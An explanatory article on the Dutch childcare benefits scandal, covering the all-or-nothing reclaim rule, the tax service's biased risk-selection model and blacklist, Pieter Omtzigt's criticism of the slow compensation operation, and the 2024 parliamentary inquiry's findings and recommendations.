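# Pieter Omtzigt on redress and accountability after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

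## The benefits scandal and Omtzigt's part in it

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch national tax service wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefit as fraudsters. It made them pay back money they had already spent on childcare, in many cases tens of thousands of euros. The childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*) brought down the government of prime minister Mark Rutte in January 2021. Pieter Omtzigt, then a member of parliament for one of the governing parties, helped expose it. Since 2021 he has argued that the state repairs the damage too slowly and still withholds the evidence.

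### How childcare benefit worked

Childcare benefit (*kinderopvangtoeslag*) dates from 2005. It covers part of what parents owe a nursery or childminder, with more for parents who earn less. About 583,000 households received it when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated the scheme in 2020. Parents estimate their own income, and the tax service pays advances based on that estimate, then settles the account after the year ends. A parent who earned more than expected, or used fewer hours of childcare, has to pay some of the money back.

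This put considerable financial risk on households even when everyone acted in good faith. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the later parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy, described a mass process that pushed the risk onto citizens without protecting them properly. Until 2011 the tax service also lacked the computer systems to check applications before paying, so it checked afterwards, sometimes five years later, when the money had long been spent.

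### A gap of €115.44

To keep the benefit, parents had to prove they had paid the full childcare bill, including the share the benefit did not cover. Under the all-or-nothing rule, if the tax service found a gap, such as a partly unpaid contribution or a missing signature, it cut the whole year's benefit to zero and claimed everything back.

The Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("Unprecedented injustice") is the report of a committee of the lower house of parliament that questioned ministers and officials about the affair. It describes the case of a parent whose childcare for 2013 cost €11,891.00. The parent could prove payments of €11,775.56, which was €115.44, or just under 1%, short of the full bill, and the tax service set the year's benefit at zero.

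Suppose for simplicity that the parent had received an advance of 80% of the costs. (The actual advances exceeded the costs, so the real settlement would have been different.) Under proportional recovery, which replaced the all-or-nothing rule at the end of 2019, the parent keeps 80% of the costs they can prove.

| | All-or-nothing rule | Proportional recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Advance received | €9,512.80 | €9,512.80 |
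| Proven costs that count | €0 | €11,775.56 |
| Benefit for the year | €0 | €9,420.45 |
| Parent repays | €9,512.80 | €92.35 |

The same missing €115.44 produces a debt about a hundred times larger under the first rule. The lowest earners received the highest benefits, so they generally faced the largest reclaims.

Parents in debt to the tax service could ordinarily ask for a personal payment plan, which matched monthly payments to the family's means and ended active collection after two years. The service refused such a plan to anyone it labelled guilty of "intent or gross negligence". Those parents had to repay the whole debt in 24 equal monthly instalments, or €396 a month in the example, and the service could seize a car or force the sale of a home if they fell behind. It gave the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. In 2020 the government reviewed a sample of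 these labels and judged 94% of them unjustified by that year's standards.

### The risk-classification model and the blacklist

In the spring of 2013 Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected rent and healthcare benefits using false addresses. Parliament and the cabinet wanted tougher checks, carried out before payment. Around the same time the tax service began using a self-learning model to choose which applications for rent and childcare benefit its staff should examine. The fullest description of the model is the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the junior finance minister to parliament.

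The model ran once a month, just before payment. It combined the draft decision for every applicant with other data, such as the number of people registered at the address. For childcare benefit, its inputs included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, the type of childcare and the distance between home and nursery. Each input raised or lowered a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff then checked by hand as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for that month. They saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. During the check, the service held back a new applicant's first payment, sometimes for months, or an existing recipient's requested increase.

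The model learned its weights from thousands of applications that staff had already judged correct or incorrect. If errors were more common when the nursery was far from home, the model found a cut-off distance and raised the score for applications beyond it. But the staff interpreted the law strictly until the end of 2019, so the model probably learned to predict where a strict official would find a defect, which is very different from predicting fraud.

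One input to the childcare model was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. A person with Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch, while a person with only foreign nationality did not and got a higher score. The tax service had included the input partly because of the Bulgarian case and partly because staff believed that foreign applicants made more mistakes. It removed the input in October 2018, by which time it predicted little. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the service could have used less intrusive means, and that the processing was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the finance minister in 2021.

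The ministry has pointed out that nationality could never select anyone by itself. That is how the model worked, but nationality still added to the score of a foreign single parent on a low income, whose other characteristics also raised it. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) reported that, from 2014 to 2019, staff checked by hand about 79,000 people whom the model had selected across both benefits. Single people, low earners and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. The same analysis found a second input linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number, which the service had used to estimate how long someone had lived in the country.

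The blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, roughly "fraud signalling facility"), was a separate system in which the tax service recorded signs of possible fraud by named people. The government acknowledged in 2020 that practices around FSV fell short of data protection law and the principles of good administration. The 2020 committee had no mandate to examine blacklists or nationality profiles. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the later inquiry's report, examined both FSV and the model as case studies.

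### Law, officials, courts and software

The all-or-nothing rule was in use before the model existed, so the model cannot have caused it. The rule came partly from the law itself. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for most disputes with the administration, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the benefits office had so many payments to make that it had to process them mechanically, and that exceptions would disrupt this. Parliament considered adding the clause anyway but passed the law without it.

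Even so, the law did not require all-or-nothing recovery. In 2009 the tax service asked the state advocate, the government's outside lawyer, whether it could set the benefit at zero when a parent had paid no contribution. The advocate thought a lower, proportional award was possible and wanted each case assessed individually, but said the strict reading, a benefit of zero, could also be argued. The service chose the strict reading because it regarded these parents as fraudsters, and later extended it to paperwork errors. The Tweede Kamer committee therefore attributed the choice to the officials who carried out the law.

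Officials also decided to target parents in groups. From 2013 a team called CAF investigated childcare agencies that it suspected of organising fraud, and the tax service stopped benefits for all of an agency's customers before examining any of them individually. Managers talked of an "80/20" split between guilty and innocent parents, but nobody had figures to support it. In the best-known case, CAF 11, investigators concluded that the agency had committed no fraud, but the parents remained suspects. The service also had a financial incentive to be strict, because it had received €25 million for extra supervision and had to earn it back each year by paying out less benefit in error.

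For years the courts could have stopped this but did not. In December 2012 the Council of State upheld a full reclaim. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, had wanted to collect only the unpaid contribution, but gave way when officials said the ruling left no other legal option. In 2016 the court held explicitly that the law left no room to consider whether a reclaim was proportionate. In April 2019 it made an exception for the parent with the €115.44 gap, because the gap was small and the payments were regular, and on 23 October 2019 it abandoned the rule altogether.

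The tax service's best argument in that last case was that people would overstate their costs and hope to escape a check if they risked nothing worse than a correction. The judges accepted deterrence as a legitimate aim, but not as a reason to deny all benefit to someone who had demonstrably paid part of the costs. They reached this decision by reinterpreting the existing law, which makes it hard to argue that the law had required the old outcome.

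The software selected files for officials to review but did not decide entitlement. Under proportional recovery, a check that found a €115 gap would have cost the parent in the example €92. Parents caught in a CAF group action could lose everything even if the model had not selected them. But the model also did harm. It delayed payments to the people who most needed them, and it exposed some groups to a ruinous rule more often than others. In 2022 the Ministerie van Financiën admitted that staff who screened fraud signals for CAF investigations had received the model's scores. Four months earlier, it had told parliament that CAF had not used the model.

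### Why the counts differ

Early accounts put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000. By 31 December 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who had registered, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), the progress report of the junior minister responsible for compensation. The total was still rising late in the process, up from 37,700 in October 2024 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2024).

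The first number was an estimate of how many people the tax service had wronged. The later one counts people who came forward, mostly before registration closed at the end of 2023, and whom UHT, the compensation body set up in 2020, then accepted. UHT looks at each file twice, quickly at first and then in a full assessment that includes the parent's own account. Some 14,740 parents failed the first check and passed the second. (Confusingly, 26,000 is also an official estimate of how many parents will claim additional damages, a different group.)

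The definition is also wide. A parent can qualify without having been formally accused of fraud, for instance because the tax service stopped the benefit without an individual assessment, demanded too many documents, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Part of the argument concerned parents whom the service had cut off for not answering its letters. UHT recognised them because nobody could show that the service had sent any letters.

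The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) called the report incorrect and incomplete, arguing that mailing records show only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how the parent replied. That is a fair objection to NRC's method, but the ministry has no better number. UHT never recorded non-response as a separate ground, and the government refuses to reopen the assessments because this would cause unrest and delay. The 43,753 is therefore a count of official recognitions, and how closely it matches the number of people wronged will probably remain disputed.

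It also leaves out children, former partners and surviving relatives, who fall under separate schemes. The children very likely outnumber the recognised parents, so any figure for "victims" depends heavily on whether it counts them.

### Omtzigt in and out of parliament

Omtzigt entered parliament in 2003 for the Christian Democratic Appeal (CDA) and worked mainly on taxes and pensions. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in the CAF 11 case, and the press took up the story a year later, but ministers still saw it as an isolated case. From 2019 Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, of the opposition Socialist Party, took up the parents' cause together. Because Omtzigt's party was in government, their questions were harder to dismiss as opposition politics. In November 2019, at parliament's insistence, the junior finance minister paused forced debt collection in the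 other CAF cases.

Leijten sat on the 2020 committee but Omtzigt did not, so its findings are not his. The committee heard ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020 and published its report on 17 December. In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, its chair, Van Dam (2020), said that ministers and top officials had had several chances to prevent, reduce or repair the harm. The report held that the tax service, the legislature and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also found that parliament had repeatedly received late, incomplete and incorrect information, a complaint Omtzigt would continue to raise.

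The cabinet sent its reply, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), on 15 January 2021, with a decree on flat-rate compensation attached, and resigned the same day. The Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021) records the debate four days later, in which one speaker warned Geert Wilders, who had blamed one man, that replacing one or a few people would not solve the problem.

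In February 2021 Omtzigt published *Een nieuw sociaal contract* ("A new social contract"), and in the March election 342,472 people voted for him personally. Days later a leaked note from the coalition talks, with the words "position Omtzigt, function elsewhere", caused an uproar in parliament. Omtzigt left the CDA in June and returned to parliament in September 2021 as an independent. In August 2023 he founded a new party, New Social Contract (NSC), named after the book, which won 20 of the 150 seats that November. The following year NSC joined the coalition behind the Schoof cabinet, so Omtzigt, who had criticised the recovery operation, now led a party that shared responsibility for it. He left parliament in May 2025 but was still speaking about the affair in 2026.

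## Omtzigt's criticism of the compensation process, and the government's reply

The recovery operation (*hersteloperatie*), which began in 2020, takes each parent through several separate procedures. UHT pays €30,000 to every parent who passes its first check, then sets the standard compensation in a full assessment. Parents who disagree can object. Other bodies handle debts and any losses above the standard amount, such as those from losing a home or job. Parents have had to wait at almost every step.

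### €30,000 after a quick check

At the end of 2020, the cabinet announced the flat payment, which became known as the Catshuis scheme after the prime minister's official residence. It was the fastest part of the operation. By October 2021, more than 20,000 parents had received the money and a pause on their debts, while about 40% of the parents UHT had checked did not qualify. Both figures come from Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2021), the record of a debate between MPs and Alexandra van Huffelen, then the state secretary (junior minister) responsible.

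Omtzigt thought the scheme had been too hasty. The cabinet had started paying before parliament could decide anything, and the Court of Audit had rebuked it for that. He also knew of parents with €100 or €200 of damage who received €30,000. He said he could accept a rough flat sum, but he had to be able to justify it to the rest of the country.

Van Huffelen did not know how many such parents there were. She pointed out that some people with small losses had wrongly carried the "intent or gross negligence" label, and that being called a fraudster had done them far more than financial harm. This is a good answer for those people, but not for a parent who once repaid €100 and never had the label. UHT had checked its early decisions for wrongful refusals, found about 2%, and added a phone call to the procedure, but Van Huffelen had no matching figure for wrongful acceptances.

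By February 2022 Omtzigt had become more critical. In the first debate with Van Huffelen's successor, Aukje de Vries, he said the cabinet should never have announced the scheme (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2022). The same parents could also claim relief for private debts, and their children would get €10,000 each. He said he had never before seen a process that cost €5 billion and satisfied nobody.

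The dispute returned in June 2026, when NRC reported on wrongly paid compensation. According to Hart van Nederland's summary of the report, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which slowed help for the real victims. Such a delay is plausible even if NRC's disputed count is too high, because everyone who passes the first check can join the later queues.

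### Waiting for the full assessment

By October 2021, nearly 50,000 parents had registered and about 4,200 had received a full assessment. Omtzigt saw this as the same pattern as in the original scandal. He said the government kept each problem out of sight for as long as it could and then improvised an emergency measure. His example was the number of parents in acute difficulty, which an early progress report had put at 80. Four months later, Inge van Dijk of the CDA quoted the latest report and said that 80 a week were coming forward.

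Omtzigt also raised the problem of missing files. Lawyers told parliament they waited two years for a client's file, and Omtzigt said parents still received files with passages blacked out. Without the file, a parent can hardly check UHT's reconstruction of what happened. He was still making this complaint in 2026, in a piece quoted in GeenStijl's *Omtzigtman witheet over doofpot Toeslagenschandaal* (2026).

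Van Huffelen replied that careful work takes time. A case handler held about five long conversations with each parent, contacted municipalities and bailiffs, and explained the final calculation in person. UHT had planned on 20 hours per parent and now needed about 50. She called this time well spent, because many parents wanted to tell their story and understand what had been done to them. Research among parents later that year partly supported her view. A D66 member told the February debate that parents had ranked care above everything else.

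The number of applicants also kept growing by hundreds every week, and Van Huffelen had written to parliament that most of them seemed to have problems other than the benefits scandal. About 47,000 people had registered by October 2021, and the total eventually reached 69,577. The first 47,000 would have needed 940,000 hours of work at 20 hours each, and all 69,577 would need almost 3.5 million at 50 hours each. These figures overstate the real workload, since some parents never needed a full assessment, but no organisation could have handled that many cases without delay.

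Even so, the cabinet had designed the scheme that drew so many people in, so its best excuse is also part of what Omtzigt criticised. It also had quicker methods available. In two pilots, UHT could give parents with only a few benefit years their financial result within a day. The Socialist Party (SP) had won a motion for such trials in December 2020 and wanted to make the one-day procedure standard, but the government considered it suitable only for a limited group.

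Omtzigt proposed that the tax service take fewer of the decisions, since it had made the mistakes and now had to admit them. He wanted fixed guidelines for each kind of loss, so that case handlers could make an offer within a day or a week, and more power for the Commissie Werkelijke Schade (CWS), the committee that then advised on additional damages. The guidelines would probably have saved time. The CWS was a less promising choice because it had finished only 47 cases, took 170 days on average, and would have had to grow enormously.

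UHT's target for 2021 was 8,300 full assessments, and its count at the end of the year was 8,500. But Mahir Alkaya of the SP noticed that the count had been 5,300 on 2 December, and that about 3,200 parents had since agreed to forgo a full assessment because €30,000 probably covered their losses. Although those parents benefited from having an answer, UHT had assessed far fewer than 8,500 files.

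In 2023 the government aimed to finish 90% of the full assessments by early 2025. UHT had completed nearly all of them by the end of 2025, according to the latest progress letter from the current state secretary, Sandra Palmen (1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)*, 2026). This step ran at most about a year late, much better than members feared in 2021, when one spoke of 2030 or later.

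### Objections and late decisions

Parents who objected to their assessment had to wait again. The day before the October 2021 debate, the National Ombudsman published a critical report on how UHT handled objections. Farid Azarkan of DENK said in the debate that UHT had missed the legal deadline on 5,700 requests for redress, more than a quarter of the total. Omtzigt asked Van Huffelen to meet the Ombudsman and produce a joint statement on how to make the process work. Some of the work was avoidable. In February 2022, Pieter Grinwis of the ChristenUnie described 200 parents who, after receiving €30,000, had appealed because nobody had made clear to them that a full assessment would follow.

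The government's 2023 plan was to clear the objections by the end of 2026, a deadline that is now weeks away.

Parents have one way to force a decision. Under Dutch administrative law, a person can give formal notice to an authority that has missed its deadline, and the authority starts to owe a daily penalty if it has not decided within two weeks. If it still does not decide, a court can set a new deadline and attach a further penalty. This gives the parent some leverage and a little money, but it does not add case handlers, so parents who have not sued may wait longer if UHT moves a case forward to meet a court's deadline.

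### Damages or an allowance

Omtzigt also objected to what the state called its payments. He told the October debate that an allowance (*tegemoetkoming*) suggests both sides were a little at fault and one is helping the other out, whereas damages (*schadevergoeding*) follow from an admission that the state broke the law. He complained that the cabinet's new bill avoided the word "damages". He wanted a list of the laws broken and the number of people affected.

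The government replied that it could not tell from every file whether officials had at some point breached a particular law. Omtzigt accepted that, but he was looking for systematic breaches and gave an example. Government auditors had found about 990 people whom the tax service treated as fraudsters because their debt exceeded a threshold of €3,000 or €5,000. In 920 of those cases, nobody had made an individual check.

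Omtzigt had been pressing the point since July 2019, when all 150 members of parliament backed his motion calling the state's conduct unlawful. A finding of unlawful conduct gives a parent a right to damages, whereas under an allowance scheme the state largely decides what to offer. In February 2022 he said that nothing had followed from the motion. He also complained that the government had not made the change to the legal definition of a benefit partner that he had requested in another motion.

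### Debts that kept running

Recognised parents received a temporary pause on debt collection, and the state and municipalities were to cancel what parents owed them. In October 2021, only about a fifth of municipalities had begun cancelling debts. For private debts, the government set up a separate scheme through Sociale Banken Nederland, an organisation of municipal credit banks. Its online portal opened on 5 January 2022, which gave the first group of parents 38 days to list their debts and enter them in the system before their pause ended on 12 February.

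Most of the warnings about renewed seizures in these two debates came from members other than Omtzigt. Van Dijk asked when parents could start using a promised emergency number for cases in which a bailiff turned up anyway. Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals said that former partners had lost their protection before the government had a scheme for them. Grinwis objected that the private scheme often paid off the arrears on a loan but not the loan itself, so parents would have to repay it from the €30,000 meant to give them a new start.

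The government replied that Sociale Banken Nederland would notify creditors within a week of an application, which should prevent seizures. According to Palmen's letter, nearly all debt applications were finished by the end of 2025. Municipal support with matters such as housing, work and health is less settled. In *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, Enneking (2026) described a bill that went to parliament only this October. It sets out the steps, time limits and available help, and gives parents abroad the same terms as parents in the Netherlands.

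### Children placed in care

Some affected families also had their children taken into care. In October 2021 Omtzigt said it was inconceivable that the government could not say how many, and that it seemed not to want to know. Figures were available by February 2022, when Edgar Mulder of the PVV spoke of 1,152 children and asked how many were back home, and Van Raan mentioned 420 placements still in force. Omtzigt asked for a better investigation and did not want the existing inspectorates to run it, because in his view they had been asleep for twenty years. He also asked whether blacklist data had reached the child protection agencies.

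An outside committee under Mariëtte Hamer investigated and published *Erfenis van onrecht* ("Legacy of injustice"). The cabinet responded on 30 June 2025, nearly four years after Omtzigt's question. In September 2026 it was still reporting on its measures for these young people, in 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026). That letter describes how state interventions accumulated, beginning with the wrongful reclaims. It is impossible to tell from the counts alone how many children the authorities would have placed in care without the debts. Money also does little for children who have already grown up away from their parents.

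### Additional damages and the princess's foundation

Parents whose losses exceeded the standard amount originally applied to the CWS. By February 2022 it had dealt with about 80 of some 500 applications, and Azarkan warned that thousands more would follow. He wanted fixed amounts, but the cabinet had considered and rejected both these and a collective settlement.

Parents now choose between two routes. At SGH, the foundation started by Princess Laurentien, they tell their story to a "listening writer", and the foundation uses that account to work out the damages. At MijnHerstel, the government's online desk, which opened last winter, they state what they think they are owed. Both routes apply the same principles. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that MijnHerstel can make an offer after a month while SGH takes three times as long,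 and that in some regions parents first have to queue for SGH. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions citing the newspaper Trouw, put that queue at 180 days. A parent could therefore wait about nine months for an offer through SGH, compared with one month through MijnHerstel.

Four in five choose SGH anyway. This is some of the best evidence for Van Huffelen's argument that parents want to be heard and will give up speed for it. But parents may instead choose SGH because their lawyers steer them towards it, or because they distrust anything the government runs.

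Omtzigt had wanted decisions taken out of the tax service's hands, and the SGH foundation partly does this. But he objected to a member of the royal house, Laurentien, having a role in redress. She is married to the king's brother, and ministers answer to parliament for members of the royal house, which makes it awkward for parliament to criticise the foundation as freely as it would any other body spending this much public money. This constitutional objection is serious, but it has little to do with the present delays, which come from a shortage of staff.

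### Omtzigt's party in charge

In July 2024 NSC took charge of the compensation operation that its leader, Omtzigt, had often criticized. Its first state secretary for the operation, Nora Achahbar, resigned that November, too soon to change much. Palmen succeeded her. As a tax service lawyer, Palmen had warned her superiors in 2017 that they were treating parents wrongly, which gave her unusual credibility in the job.

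In early 2025 a committee under Chris van Dam, who had also chaired the 2020 committee, advised the government on how to speed up compensation in a report titled *Minder beloven, meer doen* ("Promise less, do more"). Ministers had repeatedly raised expectations that UHT could not meet, and parents trusted them less after each missed date.

Under Palmen, UHT nearly finished the full assessments, and the two damages routes now share a common framework of the kind Omtzigt had found missing in 2021. NSC deserves only part of the credit, because UHT had been working through the assessments for years, and by the time MijnHerstel opened, NSC had left the cabinet and Palmen was serving without a party. Compensation for additional damages remained slow. Although Palmen was one of Omtzigt's own people, she still faced the choice between speed and individual treatment that Van Huffelen had described.

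The government wants every parent entitled to additional damages to have an offer by the end of 2027. In September 2026 Palmen told parliament that SGH was settling about 300 cases a month and needed to reach at least 675. At 675 a month, SGH would settle roughly 10,100 cases in the fifteen months from October 2026. If that is the actual caseload, the different rates would give the following results.

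| Cases settled per month | Settled by end of 2027 | Still waiting | Last case settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4,500 | about 5,600 | July 2029 |
| 450 | 6,750 | about 3,400 | August 2028 |
| 675 | about 10,100 | none | December 2027 |

If SGH continues at its old pace of 300 a month until the end of March 2027, it will need 925 a month for the rest of the year to reach the target. Alternatively, more than half of the parents in this group could switch to MijnHerstel, but so far they have shown little interest.

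Palmen has set up a taskforce to increase SGH's capacity. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), she thinks another delay would be disastrous. She is also looking at about a thousand parents who registered with SGH but have taken no further steps, and at lawyers who handle many files at once. Some of the waiting is therefore outside the state's direct control.

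Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) described irritation among members of parliament in a debate on 14 October. By then, the government was expected to miss the 2027 deadline. Palmen put the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million, so finishing in July 2029 would add about €300 million. She refused to move the deadline, partly because parents have a legal right to timely decisions and were already claiming penalty payments.

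Van Dijk suggested sorting parents into categories and helping some sooner. In 2022 she had asked for those in greatest need to go first. A D66 member now proposed bringing the simple cases forward, which would raise the monthly total fastest but could leave the worst-hit families until last. Palmen said all of this was already happening and invited people listening to the debate to sign up as writers.

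## What the 2024 inquiry found, and how Omtzigt and the government answered it

After the 2020 committee had established what happened to parents, parliament wanted to know why, and in February 2022 it set up an inquiry into thirty years of fraud policy. A parliamentary inquiry is the strongest instrument Dutch members of parliament have, because it lets them demand confidential documents and question witnesses under oath. The inquiry committee published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), on 26 February 2024. Omtzigt did not sit on the committee or help write the report.

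The committee began with eight members under Salima Belhaj of D66. Five of them, including Belhaj, Farid Azarkan and Lammert van Raan, did not return to parliament after the November 2023 election. Azarkan and Van Raan had criticised the recovery operation in the debates of 2021 and 2022. Michiel van Nispen of the SP took over as chair and finished the work with Thierry Aartsen of the VVD and Senna Maatoug of GroenLinks-PvdA.

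Because these members were partly investigating their own colleagues, they hired researchers from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam to study the public debate and the making of the laws from 1990 to February 2021. The committee itself demanded internal memos, minutes and e-mails from the benefits office and from UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits. It did not study municipalities or the recovery operation, and it never saw the data vault, a closed store of tax service files that came to light in 2026.

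### A hard climate and hard laws

The Tweede Kamer committee begins its explanation with members of parliament and journalists, who pushed each other towards a tougher line on benefit fraud in what the committee called a "parrot circuit". Much of the coverage concerned people with a migration background. The sums involved were modest. In 2013 the accountancy firm PwC put fraud in the Netherlands at at least €11 billion a year, of which social security accounted for €153 million, or about 1.4%. That year the tax service was reclaiming €1.2 billion in benefits, and the government attributed about 8% of that to fraud or improper use. Most of the rest came from ordinary corrections, for instance when people had misjudged their income.

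The parties that formed Rutte's first cabinet in 2010 also budgeted €180 million in savings from a tougher approach to fraud before they had decided what that approach would be. The figure was based on mistaken assumptions by the government's economic planning bureau, and the cabinet kept to it despite warnings.

One result was the Fraud Act of 2013. It applied to social security and not to childcare benefit, but the committee saw the same pattern in both. The act raised the maximum fine from 10% to 100% of the amount wrongly received, on top of repayment. Legislators had intended the full fine for extreme cases, but the decree implementing the act made it the standard. A person whose partner had just died and who failed to report all the details at once could have to repay everything and pay the same amount again as a fine. The Council of State had advised the cabinet to use the word "fraud"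 only for deception, but the cabinet extended it to any culpable failure to report information.

Parliament approved all this. Members often asked the right questions but still voted for the bill. They passed the Fraud Act without seeing the final decree, and they passed a bill on linking government databases without a plenary debate, although the Council of State had warned about privacy. The proposal to add a hardship clause to the benefits law never came to a vote.

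The committee believed that a harsh debate in The Hague made benefits officials act more harshly. This is difficult to show, and the committee's evidence about money is stronger.

### Officials and judges

The committee found that when the benefits office was about to miss its yearly budget target of €25 million, it subjected 2,000 more recipients to intensive checks, using staff from the department that handled objections. Parents who objected then had to wait longer. The office was supposed to decide within six weeks but sometimes took eighteen months, and it often stopped the benefit in the meantime. Some parents could no longer pay for childcare and risked having to give up work.

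Small mistakes also grew, without anyone intending it, because the system copied incorrect data from one year into the next. A reclaim could therefore cover several years and exceed €100,000. The errors that had cost parents a full year's benefit included a wrong date of birth, a missing address for the child and an incorrect hourly rate, according to the committee's written answers in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024).

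UWV applied the Fraud Act strictly, under pressure from the social affairs ministry, while several municipalities and the agency that pays state pensions found room in the same act to treat people individually. Officials' frequent defence that the law gave them no choice is therefore less convincing.

Judges also heard warnings about the all-or-nothing rule. The district court in Rotterdam departed from it several times, and the Council of State overturned every such ruling on appeal. Lower-court judges raised the problem at an informal meeting with their colleagues at the Council, which responded only with another strict ruling and gave no further reasons. The tax service is partly to blame, because its representatives regularly told judges that parents would get a personal payment plan when those parents were not eligible for one. A judge who believed this would have underestimated the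 damage. Even so, the committee concluded that the Council of State could have abandoned the rule years earlier under the same law.

The Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for social security, did better in one respect when it ruled in November 2014 that fines under the Fraud Act had to be proportionate. UWV asked whether it should review all earlier fines, and Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, decided against it, partly because of the cost. But the tribunal did not extend its reasoning to reclaims, and for years it hardly ever accepted "urgent reasons" for waiving one.

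This is why the committee held all three branches of the state responsible. Parliament could have written an exception into the law, officials could have chosen a milder reading of it, and judges could have required them to. Any of these steps would have spared many parents the worst. The committee also insisted that the scandal resulted from choices made by individuals. But it had mainly investigated causes, and much less who was to blame, and spreading responsibility so widely makes it easier for each person to avoid answering for a particular decision.

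### Profiles, nationality and shared data

The committee examined eight cases of data use in fraud control, including the risk-classification model and the FSV blacklist. It found that the benefits office had not properly tested whether the model's inputs were valid and reliable predictors. The model also could not distinguish a high risk of fraud from a high risk of error, yet the applicants it selected had to meet the same excessive demands for proof.

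No one corrected the model for bias either, which allowed a feedback loop to develop. Suppose 10,000 single parents and 10,000 couples apply, and 5% of each group make a mistake. If staff check 2,000 single parents and 500 couples, they will find about 100 errors in the first group and 25 in the second. Anyone who compares those totals without allowing for the number of checks will think single parents are four times as risky, and will check even more of them. The committee found such a loop for single parenthood. A separate rule that singled out cases with both high benefits and high risk made the imbalance worse.

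The model did not use a Dutch citizen's second nationality, but other parts of the tax service did. From 2016 to 2020 the system that paid out benefits contained Dutch citizens' dual nationality, and the Tweede Kamer committee found no legal basis for this. The CAF team ran searches on dual nationality. FSV had no legal basis either, and staff sometimes entered prohibited information about people's health or criminal record. The benefits office stopped or refused benefits because of FSV entries that it had not routinely verified.

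The benefits office then shared its risk scores with the whole tax service and with a national partnership of agencies that carried out joint fraud checks. CAF also received a list of childminding agencies from a separate project to improve childminding and combat fraud in it, but the committee could not establish what CAF had done with the list. Officials had once worked on the principle that they should share data only with good reason, but by now they shared it unless there was a reason not to.

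Social security had similar problems, though the committee judged the consequences there less severe. Joint inspection teams chose neighbourhoods with a bad reputation, without statistical support for the choice, so residents were more likely to face a check. Some of these projects used SyRI, a system that linked government databases to find possible fraud. A court saw a real risk of indirect discrimination in SyRI. In another project, officials used people's origin when developing a welfare fraud profile, but never applied the profile.

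People caught by such methods could rarely find out why. Their files were often incomplete, which also weakened their position in court. Dutch equal treatment law does not cover acts that only the state can perform, such as granting a benefit or checking for fraud. According to the committee, people who suspected that a risk profile was discriminatory therefore had no independent body to turn to. The committee also could not tell individual parents why the tax service had picked them.

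Members of parliament asked in writing whether officials had deliberately used nationality to separate groups of people. In its April 2024 answers, the Tweede Kamer committee said it could not tell because it had not studied intentions. This does not weaken its finding of unequal treatment, which depends on what officials did with the data, but it makes it harder to hold those officials personally to account. The committee also explained in the same document that by "CAF" it had meant everyone involved in that approach, across several parts of the tax service, which makes individual responsibility harder still to establish. Controle Alt Delete, a group that campaigns against ethnic profiling, also complained that the inquiry had paid too little attention to the subject.

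### Nineteen recommendations

The committee did not want to ban risk profiles. It thought they could work with proper safeguards, provided that agencies also checked people at random. Random checks show how common errors are among everyone, which makes it possible to see whether a profile finds more of them. The most important of its nineteen recommendations were:

- Agencies should use risk models sparingly, justify each selection, and never rely on them for all their checks. People should be able to contest a decision that a model helped to produce.
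- Equal treatment law should cover the state's own decisions, and the data protection authority should get at least €100 million a year.
- Parliament and the cabinet should test bills against the constitution more thoroughly, and judges should be able to test laws against it afterwards.
- The Council of State should keep its advisory role, while its judges should move to the ordinary judiciary.
- General administrative law should forbid disproportionate harm to citizens, even where a law prescribes the decision.
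- People should have at least a year, instead of six weeks, to object to decisions about benefits. They should have a right to personal contact and better access to subsidised legal aid.
- Politicians should abolish the benefits system and, until then, pay childcare support in a way that spares parents the risk of advances.
- Agencies should be free to decide whether to fine or reclaim, and fraud control should have no revenue targets.

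The committee also asked members of parliament to take more time over laws, for instance by submitting amendments a week before the vote, and to insist on getting the information that Article 68 of the constitution entitles them to.

### The debates of April 2024

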